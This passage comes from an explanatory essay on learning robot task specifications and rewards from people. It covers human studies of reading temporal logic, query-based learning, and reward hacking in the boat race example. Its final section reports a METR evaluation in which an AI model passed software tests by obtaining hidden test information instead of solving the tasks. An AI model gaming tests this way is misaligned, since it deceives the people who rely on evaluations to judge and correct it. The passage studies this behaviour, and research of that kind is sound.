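Participants gave the right answer 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random would give about 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

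The errors were also dangerous, because participants more often than not misjudged specifications that allowed blue to lose, though they were usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the gridworld, someone checking whether "recharge and avoid lava" prevents wet recharging might picture a robot on a dry route and say yes. To see the mistake, they would have to imagine a robot that goes through water.

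Translating the symbols into indented English text or arranging them as a decision tree did not significantly affect accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the text. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but participants who had it were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Some of this may be due to lack of practice, since the task was new to everyone. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether active learning, a standard teaching method, would help. Average accuracy was 65% and did not differ significantly between people who had no active learning, active learning alone, or active learning with feedback. The teaching method therefore does not explain why accuracy was higher than in the 2023 study.

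### Are rewards easier to read?

Rewards can also be hard to check. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that people may understand every feature and weight and still be unable to work out the best plan. For example, "10 for a charger, minus 4 for lava, discount factor 0.95" is easy to read, but few people would notice that a robot with this reward crosses the lava once the safe route takes 14 steps.

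Sanneman and Shah proposed four ways to measure understanding. People would describe how the robot makes decisions, identify the relevant features and their weights, choose the best of several traces, and demonstrate what they think the robot would do. The last two test whether someone can predict the robot's behaviour and not just repeat the weights.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways of explaining a reward. When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and found it more work. Showing the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity. For complex rewards, combining features into broader concepts also helped and reduced the workload.

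With a more complex agent, even a good display may not be enough on its own. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested how well 124 people understood an agent that played a simple strategy game. One display showed which parts of the screen the agent's decision depended on, and another divided its predicted reward into types. People's understanding improved significantly only when they had both displays.

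These studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't show whether a reward is easier to check than a specification. But they give designers a reason not to rely on someone checking either one by reading it.

### Asking about traces instead

Most people can judge a robot's behaviour without knowing any logic. The designer can therefore use candidate elimination, as L∗LM does, but ask a person instead of a language model. In each round, a program finds a trace that the best candidate and a high-scoring rival classify differently, and the person says whether the behaviour is acceptable. The program then lowers the score of every candidate that conflicts with the answer. It stops when no high-scoring rival classifies any trace differently from the best candidate.

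Suppose the two best candidates both require the robot to recharge and avoid lava, and the episode ends at the charger. One adds the drying rule, and the other requires the robot to step on brown immediately after blue. Both fit the demonstration "blue, brown, yellow". To find a disagreement, a program runs the two automata side by side on longer and longer traces. No trace with fewer than four tiles separates them, but this one does:

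| Tile | Drying rule | Brown immediately after blue |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Dry | Nothing required |
| Blue | Wet | Next tile must be brown |
| Plain | Wet | Failed |
| Brown | Dry | Failed |
| Yellow | Accepts | Rejects |

The designer asks, "The robot steps into water, crosses a plain tile, dries off and recharges. Is that all right?" If the person says yes, that answer favors the drying rule over the current alternative. The next alternative might let a robot recharge at any time once it has dried off, even if it gets wet again. The designer would then ask about the sequence "blue, brown, blue, yellow".

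The person might answer wrongly, so lowering a candidate's score is safer than eliminating it. If people make mistakes 5% of the time, a given answer is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable under a candidate that agrees with it as under one that disagrees, a difference of ln 19 = 2.94 points. In the earlier example with five demonstrations, the stricter rule scored only 0.95 points higher than the looser one, so a single answer could reverse their order.

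Questions can also cover situations that the demonstrations could not. Someone who has only seen a board without lava can still say whether a robot may walk on lava. However, the learner can only form this question if its vocabulary includes "red", the color of lava.

### How many questions does it take?

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) tested a method of this kind for temporal logic on finite traces. The learner starts with about ten random traces that a teacher has labelled acceptable or unacceptable, rather than with demonstrations. It lists every formula up to a given size that agrees with the labels and takes the smallest as its hypothesis. It then compares the hypothesis with the other formulas, queries the teacher about a trace on which they disagree, and removes every formula that the answer contradicts.

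In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before picking up another. At one point, the learner's hypothesis requires only that a delivery come sometime after every pickup, which would allow "pickup, pickup, deliver". The learner queries the teacher about that sequence, and the teacher rejects it, which rules out the hypothesis.

Roy and Huang prove that the learner ends with a formula equivalent to the true one if the true formula is on the list, the learner compares its hypothesis with every rival, and it can find a distinguishing trace whenever one exists. The proof also assumes correct answers. The guaranteed maximum is one question fewer than the number of logically different formulas, in addition to the initial traces. This could be millions, but the learner needed far fewer in tests with three propositions:

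| Symbols in the true formula | Formulas generated | Traces labelled, including the initial ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 55,800 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 536,000 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 3.9 million | 20.9 |

The number of questions grows slowly because one answer can remove a large share of the candidates. Halving 3.9 million candidates until one remains would take 22 questions. The learner needed slightly fewer, probably because many of the candidate formulas mean the same thing.

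The tests covered 36 target formulas, 16 of them in simulated environments where the learner could query only physically possible traces. It identified every target, using an average of 16.2 labelled traces when any sequence was allowed and 12.5 in the environments. In the environments, though, a formula only had to agree with the true one on physically possible traces to count as correct. In a taxi simulation, for example, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver them" are equivalent because the taxi cannot deliver a passenger it has not picked up.

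Asking only about traces that are possible on the current board is reasonable if the robot will stay there. If the robot will move to a board with lava, the learner should also ask about traces that are impossible on the current board.

### Why random tests are not enough

A designer might prefer to generate random traces and check whether the person agrees with the learned formula on all of them. Roy and Huang give a guarantee for this as well. If P random tests produce no disagreement, then with confidence 1 − δ the error rate on traces of that kind is at most:

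ln(1/δ) / P

With 60 tests and 95% confidence, the error rate is at most 5%.

To see what such tests miss, Roy and Huang used a version of the learner that compared each hypothesis with only three rivals and sometimes stopped too early. When any sequence was allowed, 60 random tests exposed all 44 of its wrong formulas. In the environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. The formulas that passed were wrong on at most 0.2% of random runs, so the guarantee held.

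However, random behaviour is a poor guide to what a capable robot will do. A robot acting at random rarely gets wet, dries off, gets wet again and then reaches a charger, but one carrying out the task might do so every day. A distinguishing question tests such a case directly.

### What the method still needs

The number of formulas grows about eightfold with each additional symbol. With a limit of nine symbols, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The drying rule uses nine symbols in this logic when written as

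G(blue ⇒ (G ¬yellow ∨ (¬yellow U brown)))

Roy and Huang count ¬yellow as one symbol. The complete gridworld task needs 15 symbols, which would mean roughly 8 trillion formulas at the same rate of growth. A designer with demonstrations can avoid listing them all by asking only about candidates that already score well, but the true task may not be among them.

Roy and Huang used a simulated teacher that never made a mistake, and left a study with people to future work. Their learner removes every formula that contradicts one of the teacher's answers, so a single wrong answer eliminates the formula for the true task. A teacher with a 5% error rate has a 44% chance of answering all 16 questions correctly.

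They also let the teacher explain what was wrong, for example that something required was missing. When the learner used correct hints to decide which formulas to search first, it needed up to 16% fewer labelled traces. But incorrect hints used this way cut the success rate from 100% to between 54% and 74%. When the learner used hints only to decide which rival formulas to compare first, incorrect hints did no harm, but correct ones barely reduced the number of questions.

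### Questions about rewards

Questions about traces can also expose a bad reward, although the person usually has to compare two traces instead of judging one. Suppose the designer asks the person to choose between the 3-step lava route and the safe 14-step route from the earlier example. If the person prefers the safe route, a lava penalty of 4 is too small, and the designer has found the mistake before the robot reaches a new board.

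*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses such comparisons to ask about features that earlier data left underspecified. In its user study, participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks in which a robot carried a mug. The robot had to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and a person. The laptop was underspecified in one task and the person in the other. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm explains which feature is unclear and asks for more demonstrations. Both studies told participants the four objectives in advance, so the studies tested how well people convey a task they already know, not whether people notice a missing rule.

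### Do specifications prevent reward hacking?

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues originally wrote that learning specifications can help avoid "common reward hacking bugs". A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper had no experiment in which an agent used the learned specification. The reviewer also thought the paper used "reward hacking" too broadly. The term normally means that an agent finds a loophole in an otherwise well-designed reward, but the paper applied it to any bad behaviour caused by a poorly designed one. The robot that walks through lava is not an example under the standard definition, because the penalty in its reward was just too small.

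The reviewer suggested the boat race test, from a collection of small environments for AI safety research. A boat is supposed to go round a track and receives a reward each time it crosses an arrow in the right direction. It can earn as much by going back and forth over one arrow as by completing laps.

The reviewer was convinced by the authors' reply about the boat race and raised the paper's score. The reviewer still wanted to see the experiment, which "should be easy to obtain".

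The argument is plausible for this kind of loophole. A specification could require the boat to pass all four arrows in order and return to the start. Going back and forth would not satisfy it, and repetition would earn nothing extra because a trace can score at most 1. A reward machine that rewards only the next arrow in the sequence would also stop the boat from exploiting a single arrow, so memory is enough to fix this loophole.

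But the outcome depends on the propositions. If the vocabulary contains only "crosses an arrow in the right direction", the learner cannot distinguish the four arrows. It might infer "cross an arrow four times", which fits every demonstration of a full lap. A boat that goes back and forth over one arrow also satisfies this specification.

Detectors can also create loopholes. If "red" is true only when a camera sees lava, a robot that crosses lava with its camera pointed away still satisfies "never touch lava" according to its own records.

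### Passing the wrong test

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). In some cases, the model passed a test by obtaining information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem as intended. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

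METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The result depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours |

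METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

"The submitted program passes the tests" is a yes-or-no condition, and some of these runs satisfied it. METR's usual rule also requires that the model not exploit bugs or use forbidden strategies at any point in the run. A specification can express this requirement, but someone has to think of it and have a way to detect violations.

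In principle, demonstrations could supply the missing condition. If an easy shortcut exists and skilled people never take it, that is evidence that the task forbids it. But the learner can draw this conclusion only if its model of the environment includes the shortcut, and the model will not include a bug that nobody has noticed.

Robotics researchers face the same problem when they report a success rate. *SPECOLA* (2026) presents a tool that checks simulated robot runs against signal temporal logic specifications. These can cover requirements that the success test leaves out, such as how wide the gripper opens or whether the robot freezes mid-run, and can show that the success test itself is faulty. Researchers often run a policy from hundreds of starting positions and cannot watch every run, so the tool's robustness scores help them choose which ones to watch. These checks are harder on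 physical robots because sensor readings arrive at different times and with different delays.
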